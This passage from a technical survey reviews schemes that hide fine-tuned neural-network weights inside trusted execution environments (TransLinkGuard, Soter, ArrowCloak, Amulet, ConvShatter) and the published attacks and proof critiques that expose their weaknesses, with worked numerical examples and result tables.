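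Saini and colleagues also tried having the TEE mix a random subset of the stored vectors each time. This makes the masks look less regular, but every mask still lies in the same K-dimensional space. The attacker needed more samples but still succeeded.

### The target was a reconstruction

The algebra shows that a small stored set is almost certainly unsafe in a scheme like this. That may not break TransLinkGuard itself, because the original paper doesn't prescribe a stored set. Li, Xie and colleagues call the mask one-time and, following Slalom, have the owner or the TEE compute its correction term beforehand. Saini and colleagues added the stored vectors and call the result a "TLG-like system".

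They justify this by arguing that fresh masks take so much computation that designers have to store a set, and they describe the practice as mainstream. Their own survey only partly supports that claim. It lists three systems that explicitly rely on a stored set. Two of them, Soter and TSQP, use it to check the host's arithmetic, and the third is for training networks. The survey puts TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet, GroupCover and TEESlice in a separate group that "would require such a design to scale efficiently". This is a prediction about what engineers would do to make the systems efficient. It may well be right, but TEESlice's designers, for example, explicitly warned against using any mask twice.

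The timing comparison also leaves out the option the original paper recommends, which is to prepare single-use correction terms while the device is idle. At the measured speed, one processor core would need about 24 minutes to prepare for a thousand tokens, counting both prompt and answer, so eight idle hours would cover about 20,000 tokens. This might be enough for someone who asks a few questions a day, but not for a busy office.

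Saini and colleagues timed the masking on real SGX hardware but ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol. The simulation matters less here than it would for a statistical attack, because this attack uses exact algebra. The more important assumption is that the host can choose which activations the TEE masks. TransLinkGuard makes this easy, because the TEE receives the activations a from the host and cannot check whether they came from a real prompt. The randomised test used in Slalom and SLIP would not be enough to prevent this, because it checks matrix multiplications, and these activations also depend on attention and a ReLU. Saini and colleagues did not test a host that follows the protocol and only observes, so their results don't show how much such a host could recover.

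### Ways to keep the masks fresh

In the remedy that Saini and colleagues discuss in most detail, which TEESlice's designers also offered, a trusted server prepares single-use correction terms and sends them to the device. This removes the flaw, but a language model needs many correction terms. If the TEE regenerates the masks from a short seed and downloads only the correction terms, LLaMA-3 8B needs 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token. A thousand tokens, or a few pages of text, would require downloading about half a gigabyte.

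The *SpliTEE* prototype (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-use masks can work if they are prepared in time. It protects a user's prompt from the company running the model, so it doesn't hide the weights. Its TEE keeps a "noise bank" of masks with matching correction terms and uses each entry only once. On two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, this was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel TDX virtual machine. But *SpliTEE* keeps the second feed-forward matrix, which TransLinkGuard masks, inside the TEE, because it uses floating-point arithmetic and the noise needed at that point would be so large that rounding errors would spoil the answers.

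A TEE could also watch for suspicious requests and slow them down or end the session. The attack needs over 14,000 requests per layer on LLaMA-3 8B, which the TEE could detect. Saini and colleagues didn't test such defences and point out that they would leave the underlying flaw in place. *Amulet* takes a more principled approach to a related risk. It adds a one-time mask to the model's input so that users can't steer the disguised values through their choice of prompt.

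None of these lets the device itself produce a fresh correction term with little computation. Saini and colleagues leave that as an open problem and suggest that solving it may require new cryptography or hardware.

### The same shortcut in integrity checks

Soter and TSQP, a 2025 scheme for networks with low-precision weights, do use small stored sets as published, to detect when the host returns wrong answers. At startup, Soter's TEE prepares ten random inputs for a layer and computes the correct output for each. During use, it mixes the stored inputs into a new test input, hides it among the real activations and checks the host's answer against the same mixture of the known outputs.

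This works only if the host can't tell the tests from the real activations. But every test input lies in the same ten-dimensional space, which generally doesn't contain the real activations. In simulations, Saini and colleagues identified the tests every time once they had seen enough traffic, without choosing any inputs. A dishonest host could then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

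The evidence here is slightly weaker than for the masks, because the simulation drew the real activations at random from a normal distribution. Activations in a trained network have much more structure, some of which could make the tests harder to separate out. Still, a check that relies on the host not noticing a ten-dimensional pattern is a poor one, particularly when a better one is available. Slalom and SLIP use a test that keeps the secret random numbers inside the TEE, whereas Soter sends the host a new mixture of its secrets with every check.

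## ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak: leakage through resemblance to a public model

Fresh masks would protect TransLinkGuard against the attack that Saini and colleagues tested, but they would not protect the weights that the host already holds. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with the public checkpoint can undo the disguise on those weights in TransLinkGuard and four other schemes, whatever masks the TEE uses. Their attack, ArrowMatch, works because a disguised weight vector still points in almost the same direction as the public vector it came from. They also proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that changes the directions, but another team broke it a year later.

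### Fine-tuning barely turns a weight vector

Wang and colleagues treat each row of W as a vector (they write the matrix the other way round, so for them it is a column). Each vector has a length and a direction, like an arrow, and cosine similarity compares only the directions:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| = √(a·a) is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

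Suppose a public model contains the vector (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The dot product of the two vectors is 24.9 and their lengths are 5 and about 4.98, so their cosine similarity is 0.9996. If the owner multiplies the private vector by a secret number, say 5, the host receives (15.5, 19.5). The dot product and the private vector's length are both five times as large, so the similarity to (3, 4) is still 0.9996. The similarity to another public vector, (4, −3), is only 0.03.

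Real models behave much like this example. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned vectors with public ones, using three models and four datasets. The average similarity between a fine-tuned vector and its own public version was 0.9994, an angle of about two degrees. The average was 0.20 for the next most similar public vector and 0.005 for one picked at random. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the correct match is easy to identify.

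Wang and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model has to keep the general abilities of the public model, which limits how far its weights can move. They also cite research showing that the weight changes from fine-tuning have low rank. A low-rank change can still be large, so the measured angles are better evidence of the resemblance.

Most of the surveyed schemes disguise weight vectors by shuffling them, which changes their positions, or scaling them, which changes their lengths. Even a slow TEE can easily undo both operations, but neither changes a vector's direction.

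### The schemes that ArrowMatch broke

Wang and colleagues tested Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo, a 2024 scheme for training networks in the cloud.

Soter multiplies all the weights it sends outside the TEE by one secret number, and the TEE divides the host's result by that number. Changing the number from time to time doesn't affect the directions of the weight vectors.

TSQP's scaling comes from low-precision networks, which store their weights as small whole numbers that share a scale. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the weights 0.06 and −0.04 become 3 and −2. The host receives the whole numbers, and the TEE keeps the scale and multiplies the host's result by it. The owner also trains the model to be less like the public one. Wang and colleagues found that this training can't go very far without reducing the model's accuracy.

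ShadowNet's random filters change the vectors' directions, but the host also has those filters, and Wang and colleagues consider additions of this kind easy to remove.

Wang and colleagues ran the attack on BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and a vision transformer (ViT), in 12 combinations of model and task. These models are small by current standards, and the largest has 1.5 billion weights. The attacker knew the public checkpoint and could collect the victim model's answers to a limited number of queries, less than 1% of the number of examples in its training data. ArrowMatch used the vectors' directions to work out where each one belonged, then used the victim model's answers to adjust their lengths. It put at least 99.98% of the vectors in the right place in every model for which they report this figure.

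The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

| Scheme | Disguise | Attacker uses the disguised weights unchanged | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soter | Scaling, with 20% of the weights kept in the TEE | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | Scaling, plus training away from the public model | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | Scaling and shuffling | 0.62 | 1.68 |
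| ShadowNet | Scaling, shuffling and random filters | 0.65 | 1.67 |

The white-box baseline was 1.70, so even TSQP closed less than a tenth of the gap between no protection and the black-box baseline. The multiples are lower than in the TEESlice tests because the black-box surrogates were more accurate here. Several tasks have only two or three possible answers, so even guessing gives a fair score. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the black-box surrogate of BERT scored 55%. ArrowMatch surrogates scored 90% to 92%, and the white-box surrogate scored 92%.

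The third column helps explain why these schemes seemed safe to their designers. Like the original tests of ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, it covers only an attacker who doesn't try to remove the disguise.

The attack also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Surrogates of three such models reached 1.66 to 1.70 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.75 times for the white-box baseline.

### ArrowCloak turns the vectors

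ArrowCloak adds a secret vector v to the weights. The owner makes v by multiplying each of a layer's weight vectors by a secret number and adding up the results. Each weight vector w then becomes

pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from vector to vector, while v is the same for the whole layer. Finally, the owner shuffles the vectors.

In this small example, v is simply the sum of the three weight vectors, (0, 0, 3).

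| Original vector | p | q | Vector that the host receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 9 | (2, 4, 29) |
| (2, −1, 1) | 3 | 7 | (6, −3, 24) |
| (−3, −1, 1) | 1 | 8 | (−3, −1, 25) |

The vectors that the host receives all point mostly along v. The first one's similarity to its original has dropped from 1 to 0.54.

The TEE can undo this with little work. For an activation x, the host returns (pw + qv)·x, which equals p(w·x) + q(v·x), so the true output is

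w·x = [host's answer − q(v·x)] / p

If x is (2, 1, 1), the host returns 37, 33 and 18 in shuffled order. The TEE puts them back in order, computes v·x = 3, and recovers the outputs (37 − 9·3)/2 = 5, (33 − 7·3)/3 = 4 and (18 − 8·3)/1 = −6, the same as the original vectors would have given. In the full scheme, the TEE also masks the activation and subtracts a correction term, as in Slalom.

Sharing v reduces the TEE's work, because the TEE has to compute v·x only once per layer for each activation. For a 768 by 768 matrix, undoing the disguise takes about 2,300 multiplications and divisions, compared with nearly 590,000 multiplications for the full product. The scheme also improves on ShadowNet's random filters, since v never leaves the TEE.

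ArrowCloak can also disguise the multiplications in attention, where Slalom's masks save no work. The TEE adds multiples of one secret vector to both activation matrices being multiplied, so it can correct the result with a few matrix-vector products.

ArrowCloak worked well against ArrowMatch. Surrogates averaged 1.10 times the black-box baseline, and the similarity between disguised vectors and their public versions fell to about 0.10. Giving the attacker up to half as much data as the victim model's training set didn't change the average. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, slightly longer than with ShadowNet but 3.6 times faster than running entirely in the TEE. As with the other schemes, the 6.4 seconds excludes the time to prepare correction terms.

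These tests used an attack that depends on the similarity ArrowCloak was built to remove, so Wang and colleagues needed another argument to show that different attacks would also fail.

### The claimed link to Learning with Errors

For this they turned to Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers use as a basis for encryption and digital signatures. It starts with a secret list of whole numbers, s, and a large collection of equations about s, each slightly wrong:

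b = a·s + e (modulo u)

In each equation, a is a random list of numbers and e is a small random error. The task is to find s from a and b.

Suppose the modulus u is 11 and the secret s is (3, 5). With a = (1, 2), the exact result is 13, or 2 modulo 11, and an error of 1 makes it 3. With a = (4, 1), the exact result is 17, or 6 modulo 11, and an error of −1 makes it 5. Solving these two equations as if they were exact gives (1, 1) instead of (3, 5). With only 121 possible secrets, one could try them all and keep the one that best fits a longer list of equations. With hundreds of numbers in s and a large modulus, nobody knows an efficient way to find s.

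Wang and colleagues noticed that ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation of a similar form:

public weights = disguised weights × K + (public weights − private weights)

K is the matrix that reverses the disguise. The attacker knows the public weights, which correspond to b, and the disguised weights, which correspond to a, but not K, which corresponds to s. The changes made by fine-tuning act as the errors. Wang and colleagues proposed converting all these numbers to integers and concluded that finding K was an LWE problem. They also checked that the fine-tuning changes were roughly normally distributed and spread widely enough to serve as errors.

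### Three objections

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, argue that none of this shows that ArrowCloak is hard to undo.

Their most basic objection is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Basing a scheme's security on LWE requires showing that any efficient method of breaking the scheme would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues only rewrote their own problem to look like LWE, and an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one. For example, factoring large numbers is hard in general, but a million is easy to factor.

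They also object that the equation no longer holds after the conversion to integers, which multiplies every number by the same large factor before rounding. With a factor of 256, 0.5 × 0.5 becomes 128 × 128 = 16,384, but the correct answer, 0.25, becomes 64. Slalom avoids this mismatch by dividing each product by 256. The ArrowCloak argument has no such step, and working modulo u doesn't fix the mismatch. The modulus also matters because LWE without one is easy to solve under mild conditions.

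Liu and colleagues' remaining objection is that ArrowCloak does not generate its numbers the way standard LWE does. In standard LWE, the lists a are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. In ArrowCloak, the disguised weights and the fine-tuning changes both depend on the same private weights, and K has a special structure. Wang and colleagues checked only the distribution of the errors on their own, which does not show how the errors relate to the other quantities.

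In July 2026, Chiang and colleagues had already criticised the LWE argument in their preprint *MOSAIC*. According to Liu and colleagues, an appendix to the preprint notes that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise produces distinguishable results. If those changes behaved like LWE errors, the difference should be hard to detect. The preprint doesn't test whether anyone can recover the weights.

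A scheme can be secure even when the argument for it fails, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a weakness in ArrowCloak itself.

### The pattern that a shared vector leaves

In the small example, v points along the third axis, so it changes only the third number of each vector. The first two numbers of each disguised vector are still exact multiples of the original ones. (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), and (6, −3) is three times (2, −1). In a real layer, v doesn't line up with an axis, but the vector's components at right angles to v are still exact multiples of the originals. For a vector of 768 numbers, this is true in 767 independent directions.

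Masks mixed from a small stored set had the same kind of flaw. ArrowCloak adds a rank-one matrix to a layer.

An attacker can find v because it appears in every disguised vector and is usually much longer than any single weight vector, since the owner makes it by adding up many of them. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, v stands out more clearly from the rest of the matrix as the layer gets wider. In the layers they measured, they estimated its direction to within 0.032 degrees from the disguised weights alone. After an attacker removes that direction, the remaining parts of the vectors again resemble the public checkpoint.

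The resulting attack, called ArrowRevelio, requires the public checkpoint and the disguised weights, but no queries to the victim model and no training data. In tests on six combinations of model and task, using the settings in ArrowCloak's released code, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the disguised vectors to the right public ones. The table compares the original and recovered models. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both give the same answer or, for outlining polyps in medical images, a similar measure of overlap.

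| Model and task | Original model's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two tests used versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, and gave less exact results. Images from the recovered models had the same main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. But ArrowCloak gave classifiers almost no protection.

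The whole attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT. It makes no queries, so the owner can't stop it by limiting how often the attacker uses the model. Wang and colleagues suggest changing ArrowCloak's secrets periodically, but this wouldn't help either, since one copy of the disguised weights is enough.

Liu and colleagues also checked Wang and colleagues' conditions for the errors. All the layers they tested had a wide enough spread, but this is a weak requirement because scaling up the weights before rounding also scales up the spread. The changes were normally distributed in all 73 BERT layers, but in only one of the 48 layers in the ViT trained on CIFAR100 and in none of the layers in the image generators. Meeting the conditions didn't make a model safer. BERT met them all and was recovered almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues also built an artificial ViT with normally distributed changes and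 still matched 99.9% of its vectors.

Zhou and colleagues have since included ArrowCloak and TSQP in an attack on a whole family of weight transformations.

### Adding more secret vectors

An obvious fix is to use several secret vectors instead of one. With r secret vectors, each disguised weight vector contains a different mixture of all r, and the part the owner adds has rank r. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT with 768-dimensional vectors. The last column compares the work of undoing the disguise with the work of running all the protected multiplications in the TEE.

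| Rank | Vectors matched correctly | Agreement with the original | TEE work for undoing the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Even at rank 512, the secret vectors leave 256 dimensions uncovered, which is enough for the attacker to match nearly every vector. The attacker loses the part of each weight vector that lies in the same dimensions as the mask, because the two are hard to separate there. As the rank grows, so does the lost part, and the recovered model gets worse.

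SST-2 has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic to undo the obfuscation as it would to run the layers itself, so there is no reason to use the host. At rank 256 the TEE still does half that arithmetic, and the recovered model agrees with the original on about three quarters of inputs. The comparisons of the TEE's work count operations, not measured time.

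A wider model would probably face the same trade-off. For a square matrix, the TEE's share of the work depends on the fraction of dimensions that the secret vectors cover. Covering a third of them takes about two-thirds as many multiplications as the full product, whether the matrix is 768 or 4,096 wide.

Low-rank masks can still protect data in some settings. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies a scheme in which a user adds fresh low-rank masks to two matrices before a server multiplies them. If the matrices contain only zeros and ones, all equally likely, a mask of rank 10 leaves the server with less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any given entry, however much computing power it has.

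That guarantee depends on the server knowing nothing about the matrices, and it weakens as they become more predictable. In the scheme that Cohen and colleagues analyse most fully, the server can rule out every original that differs from the masked matrix by a matrix of higher rank than the mask, but the relative likelihood of the remaining originals doesn't change. If only one of them was plausible to begin with, the server can identify it. These results don't apply directly to ArrowCloak, which uses ordinary decimals and computes v from the weights. But they help explain why a mask that works for random data can fail for a fine-tuned model, since the attacker already has a close estimate of the weights.

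*MOSAIC* proposes a scheme that combines low-rank factors with additional noise, so the complete mask need not have low rank. Its security depends on a computational problem being hard to solve, and the user gets back an approximate answer.

### Models with no public checkpoint

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both compare the disguised weights with the checkpoint from which the owner fine-tuned the model. Wang and colleagues assume that such a checkpoint exists because training from scratch costs too much for most owners. They write that without one, ArrowCloak remains effective and simpler schemes may also be good enough, but they don't report a test of this.

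To recover a fine-tuned model, an attacker needs the public checkpoint it was fine-tuned from, not just a similar model. Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a different public model, which had the same architecture but came from a separate training run. Only 0.09% of the matches were correct, about what guessing would give, and the recovered model scored 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. With the right checkpoint, the same attack matched every vector correctly and the recovered model scored 91.06%.

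This helps developers who train their own models and publish none of the weights. They could lose this protection if they later release an earlier version of the model, depending on how much the weights have changed since that version.

ArrowCloak may be little better than the schemes it was meant to replace, even against an attacker who has no public model. Liu and colleagues estimate the direction of v from the disguised weights alone. Once the attacker removes v, only the scaling and shuffling hide most of each vector. Neither team measured how well those protect the weights when the attacker has no public model to compare them with.

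## Amulet and ConvShatter: mixing the weights more thoroughly

In ShadowNet, GroupCover and ArrowCloak, the TEE has to undo the disguise after every layer, so these schemes can only use disguises that take little computation to undo. Amulet, a scheme from December 2025, avoids this limit by leaving the disguise on until the end of the network. ConvShatter, which Zheng and colleagues published a month later in the MirageNet paper, still has the TEE restore every layer's output. It hides each image filter behind a secret mixture of other filters and adds decoys.

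### Leaving the mask on

*Amulet* treats several activations at once, as the rows of a matrix X. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, computes

Y = XWᵀ + b

where b is the bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds to every row. The TEE draws secret square matrices P, Q_0 and Q_1, each of which has an inverse. The host receives

X̃ = PXQ_0

W̃ = Q_0⁻¹WᵀQ_1

P mixes the rows of X with one another, and Q_0 mixes the numbers within each row. When the host multiplies the two, it gets

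X̃W̃ = PXQ_0 · Q_0⁻¹WᵀQ_1 = PXWᵀQ_1

Q_0 cancels with its inverse, although the host has neither, leaving the correct product multiplied by P on the left and Q_1 on the right. The next layer's disguised weights begin with Q_1⁻¹, so the host can feed this result straight into them. The TEE also disguises the bias with P and Q_1, so the host can add it directly.

The table checks this on the weights from the earlier examples, without a bias. The activations are (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the correct outputs are (8, 9) and (5, 5). P has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), Q_0 has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q_1 has rows (1, 2) and (1, 3).

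| Matrix | Where | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked activations, PXQ_0 | Host | (7, 5) | (10, 7) |
| Disguised weights, Q_0⁻¹WᵀQ_1 | Host | (−4, −11) | (11, 29) |
| Product of the two | Host | (27, 68) | (37, 93) |
| Product after removing P and Q_1 | TEE | (8, 9) | (5, 5) |

In a full network, the TEE takes the last step only once, after the final layer, which makes it practical for Amulet to mix every weight in a matrix with every other. For convolutions, Amulet's Q matrices mix the channels in the same way. Undoing such a thorough mixture takes about as many multiplications as the layer itself. GroupCover therefore mixes filters only within small groups, and a September 2026 defence by Zhou and colleagues mixes on both sides but combines only a couple of weight vectors at a time.

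### Nonlinear steps on the host

The host also has to run the nonlinear steps, which is harder. Adding a mask to a number before a ReLU gives the wrong answer, as the first section showed, but multiplying by a positive number c does no harm:

ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x)

Shuffling the numbers doesn't interfere with ReLU either, so Amulet converts the mixture into a combination of scaling and shuffling before each ReLU and converts it back afterwards.

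To do this, the host enlarges the masked activation by replacing each number with a small block, namely that number times a random matrix R_2. (Mathematicians call this a Kronecker product and write it ⊗.) It then multiplies the result by two matrices that the TEE has prepared, M_1 and M_2. These contain the inverses of P and Q, which remove the mixing, but the TEE has combined the inverses with secret shuffles and two more random matrices, R_1 and R_3. If each π is a shuffle, the host ends up with

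M_1(X̃ ⊗ R_2)M_2 = π_3(π_1Xπ_2 ⊗ R_1R_2R_3)π_4

All the random matrices here have positive entries. Suppose the activation contains −3 and 8, and R_1R_2R_3 contains 0.5 and 0.2. The host gets −1.5, −0.6, 4 and 1.6 in shuffled order. ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 4 and 1.6, which are the correct multiples of ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(8) = 8. The host then reverses the conversion to get P·ReLU(X)·Q, ready for the next layer.

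BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU that doesn't scale in this way. For GELU, the TEE chooses the random matrices so that their product contains exactly one entry equal to 1. Two more matrices select the results that belong to that entry and reapply the mixing.

Amulet easily handles attention, which TEESlice's additive masks could not. It multiplies the queries and the keys, the two activations that attention compares, by secret matrices that cancel when the host multiplies the activations together. The host gets the correct scores with the tokens in shuffled order, and the next step, softmax, works in any order. These formulas work for BERT, where every token can attend to every other. In GPT-2, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the order matters, and Amulet gives no formula for that case.

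Amulet runs every layer on the host, so the TEE handles only the network's input and final output. The TEE exchanges data with the host twice per run, however deep the network is, whereas ShadowNet does so at every layer. In exchange, the host must do four additional matrix multiplications for each ReLU. When timed on their own, Amulet's ReLU and GELU were still 1.5 to 3 times as fast as sending the data into the TEE, but the advantage shrank as the inputs grew. The conversion matrices also take up storage, enlarging ResNet-18 from 43 to 56 MB and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB.

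### Which secrets change between runs

The TEE disguises the weights once with fixed Q matrices, and the host keeps that version for as long as the model is installed. For each run, the TEE draws new shuffles, new R matrices and a new additive mask T for the input. It sends the host P(X − T)Q_0, and the host adds back P·TWᵀ·Q_1 after the first layer. This correction is like Slalom's, except that only one layer needs it.

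It is less clear whether P changes between runs. Amulet lists P among the matrices that the TEE draws fresh for each run, but in its theorem about the first layer, P stays the same in every run and only T changes.

### Speed and accuracy

Amulet was tested on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H processor, which supports SGX, and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super. The tests covered 12 models: AlexNet, VGG16, five sizes of ResNet, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. The protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones on the GPU. For GPT-2 the ratio was about 2.9 at every size.

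On the image networks, Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. (BERT and GPT-2 didn't fit in the TEE.) Amulet was also 1.5 to 3 times as fast as TEESlice and TSQP. The comparison with TSQP is somewhat unfair, because the Amulet paper replaced TSQP's low-precision arithmetic, the main source of its speed, with ordinary decimals so that all the methods did the same calculation.

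These ratios leave out the preparation, which the TEE can do while the device is idle.

| Model | Preparation including the weights | Preparation for each later run |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.471 s | 0.005 s |
| VGG16 | 0.096 s | 0.008 s |
| ResNet-18 | 0.069 s | 0.006 s |
| BERT | 4.248 s | 0.709 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.475 s | 0.723 s |

A few milliseconds per photograph is a great improvement on the schemes that need a correction term for every layer. The results for language models look less promising. The models were tested on judging film reviews, which takes one run per review, but a chatbot runs the network again for every token. If each token needed as much preparation as a review, preparing for a thousand tokens from the smallest GPT-2 would take 12 minutes.

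The protected models gave the same top answer as the originals in every test. Rounding errors were around 0.0001 in the image networks but reached 0.017 in the largest GPT-2. Adding a final normalisation step, which rescales the outputs, reduced the GPT-2 errors to below 0.000001. Rescaling keeps the top answer the same but changes the probabilities of the others, so Amulet's designers are only partly right that it doesn't affect the final output. The change matters for a chatbot that picks its words at random according to those probabilities.

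### What Amulet's proofs establish

Amulet makes the strongest security claim of any weight-hiding scheme covered so far. It claims that the host learns nothing about the weights, however many runs it observes and whatever inputs it chooses, and is no better off than someone who sees only the final labels. It presents three theorems, for the first layer, the nonlinear steps and the remaining linear layers. Each states that the mutual information between the secret and what the host sees is zero, which means that the host's observations don't change the probability of any possible secret.

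The central step in the proof for the weights is that any disguised matrix W̃ could have come from any original W, because some choice of secret matrices turns one into the other. This requires W and W̃ to have the same rank, a condition the proof omits. Even if every original is possible, W̃ could still make some more likely than others. To prevent this, the secret matrices must be chosen so that any given W̃ is equally likely whatever W was.

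Arithmetic modulo a prime would make this possible. There are then finitely many invertible matrices, so the TEE can draw one uniformly, and multiplying any invertible W by it gives a uniformly random result, much like a one-time pad. The theorems assume "uniformly sampled invertible matrices" of this kind. But Amulet works with decimals, and no uniform distribution covers all invertible matrices of decimals, so it draws each entry between −1 and 1 instead. Doubling every weight in W then doubles every number in W̃, so the size of the disguised numbers is evidence about the size of the originals, though this leak may be harmless.

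The theorem about nonlinear steps has a more basic problem, which is that the host can learn something about the activation by counting its negative numbers. It can do this because the signs must survive for it to apply ReLU. The proof considers the masked activation and the conversion matrices separately, but the host multiplies them together in every run. The theorem about the remaining linear layers relies on this one and also assumes that the secret matrices are independent, which isn't true in attention, where the same secret matrix appears in the disguises of all four weight matrices.

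The proofs don't establish perfect secrecy for Amulet as built, though this doesn't show that anyone can recover a model from it. Evidence for its security therefore has to come from testing, and there has been very little. Its designers ran no extraction attack. They compared the statistical distributions of the disguised and original weights and found them very different, which they take as a sign that Amulet resists attacks based on resemblance. However, ArrowCloak's disguised vectors also looked unrelated to the public ones and still contained a recoverable pattern.

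### ConvShatter: shared filters and decoys

ConvShatter is less ambitious. It works only on convolutional layers, and the TEE restores the true output after each one. In the version that Zheng and colleagues set out as an algorithm, the owner draws some random filters for each layer, K_1, K_2 and so on, and a secret coefficient c for each. The owner then subtracts the same mixture of them from every real filter:

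w′_i = w_i − (c_1K_1 + c_2K_2 + …)

The host receives the altered filters, the shared filters K and some decoy filters that don't affect the answer. The TEE keeps the coefficients and a record of which filters are which.

In this example, the real filters are again (2, 3) and (1, 4). The shared filters are (1, 2) and (3, 1), with coefficients 2 and 1, so the mixture is (5, 5) and the altered filters are (−3, −2) and (−4, −1). The decoy is (2, −1). The activation is (1, 2), and the mask is (9, 4).

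| Step | Where | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | TEE | (1, 2) + (9, 4) | (10, 6) |
| Apply the altered filters | Host | (−30 − 12, −40 − 6) | (−42, −46) |
| Apply the shared filters | Host | (10 + 12, 30 + 6) | (22, 36) |
| Apply the decoy | Host | 20 − 6 | 14, which the TEE ignores |
| Mix the shared outputs | TEE | 2·22 + 1·36 | 80 |
| Restore the real filters' outputs | TEE | (−42 + 80, −46 + 80) | (38, 34) |
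| Unmask | TEE | (38, 34) − (30, 25) | (8, 9) |

Because one mixture serves the whole layer, the TEE computes it once and then needs only one addition per output number, far less work than GroupCover requires. As in ShadowNet, the host holds the random filters that cover the real ones, but ConvShatter uses a secret mixture as the cover instead of a single filter and includes decoys among the shared filters. Zheng and colleagues don't analyse what the host could learn from the sharing.

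The owner also shuffles channels. A filter has one slice for each input channel, and the layer adds up the slices' results. If the owner reorders the slices and the TEE reorders the activation's channels to match, the total stays the same, but the filter no longer lines up slice by slice with its public version.

The owner fixes all these secrets when preparing the model. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing the shuffles between sessions, with negligible overhead, to make attacks harder. Zhou and colleagues, who did not study ConvShatter, warn that in the lightweight schemes they did study, frequent changes can make attacks easier, because the host collects several differently disguised versions of the same weights.

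### Fresh masks or stored ones

Zheng and colleagues call the mask on the activations a one-time pad, which would mean a fresh mask for each use. Their two algorithms are inconsistent with this description and with each other. The preparation algorithm draws a single mask and stores its correction terms. The inference algorithm draws a new mask for each input but subtracts the stored correction terms, which correspond to the old mask.

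That can't give correct outputs. In the example, the correction terms are (30, 25) for the mask (9, 4) but (13, 9) for the mask (5, 1). ConvShatter's measured accuracy was identical to the original models', so the software must do something else. If it reuses the stored mask, the host can cancel the mask by subtraction. If it prepares fresh correction terms, it has to do the same amount of preparation as Slalom. Zheng and colleagues rate the amount of preparation as high for Slalom but low for ConvShatter, and they report no measurement of either.

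### ConvShatter's results

Zheng and colleagues tested AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16 on three image datasets. They measured speed only on AlexNet, and they don't name the processor, graphics card or type of TEE they used.

| Images per second | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline with a TEE and a GPU | 7,975 | 8,029 |
| ConvShatter | 5,860 | 5,543 |
| GroupCover | 4,560 | 4,430 |

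ConvShatter was therefore 25% to 29% faster than GroupCover. The paper lists latency among its measures but has no table of it, and says only that the TEE needs less than a millisecond per layer.

The scheme has no security proof. Zheng and colleagues trained surrogates on the victim model's answers, tried to match disguised filters with public ones by cosine similarity, and fine-tuned the exposed model on 1% to 10% of the training data. They also list statistical tests for spotting the decoys, but don't report separate results for them. On average, surrogates reached 0.56 times the black-box baseline, and they stayed below it with anywhere from 500 to 30,000 queries.

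ConvShatter's figure of 0.56 shows only that the particular attacks tested failed to remove its disguise. An attacker who ignores the exposed weights gets 1.00 by definition, so one who scores 0.56 has been misled by the disguised weights and would have done better without them. A figure below 1 therefore isn't extra protection, though Zheng and colleagues present 0.56 as much better than GroupCover's 1.14. Attackers who used ShadowNet's disguised weights unchanged were also misled, but ArrowMatch then brought surrogates close to the white-box baseline.

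Zheng and colleagues also report that disguising the first quarter to third of the layers is typically enough. That would leave most of the fine-tuned weights exposed, and the evidence that it is enough comes from the same attacks. They leave attention and depthwise layers to future work, so ConvShatter can't yet protect a language model or MobileNet.

### No outside tests so far

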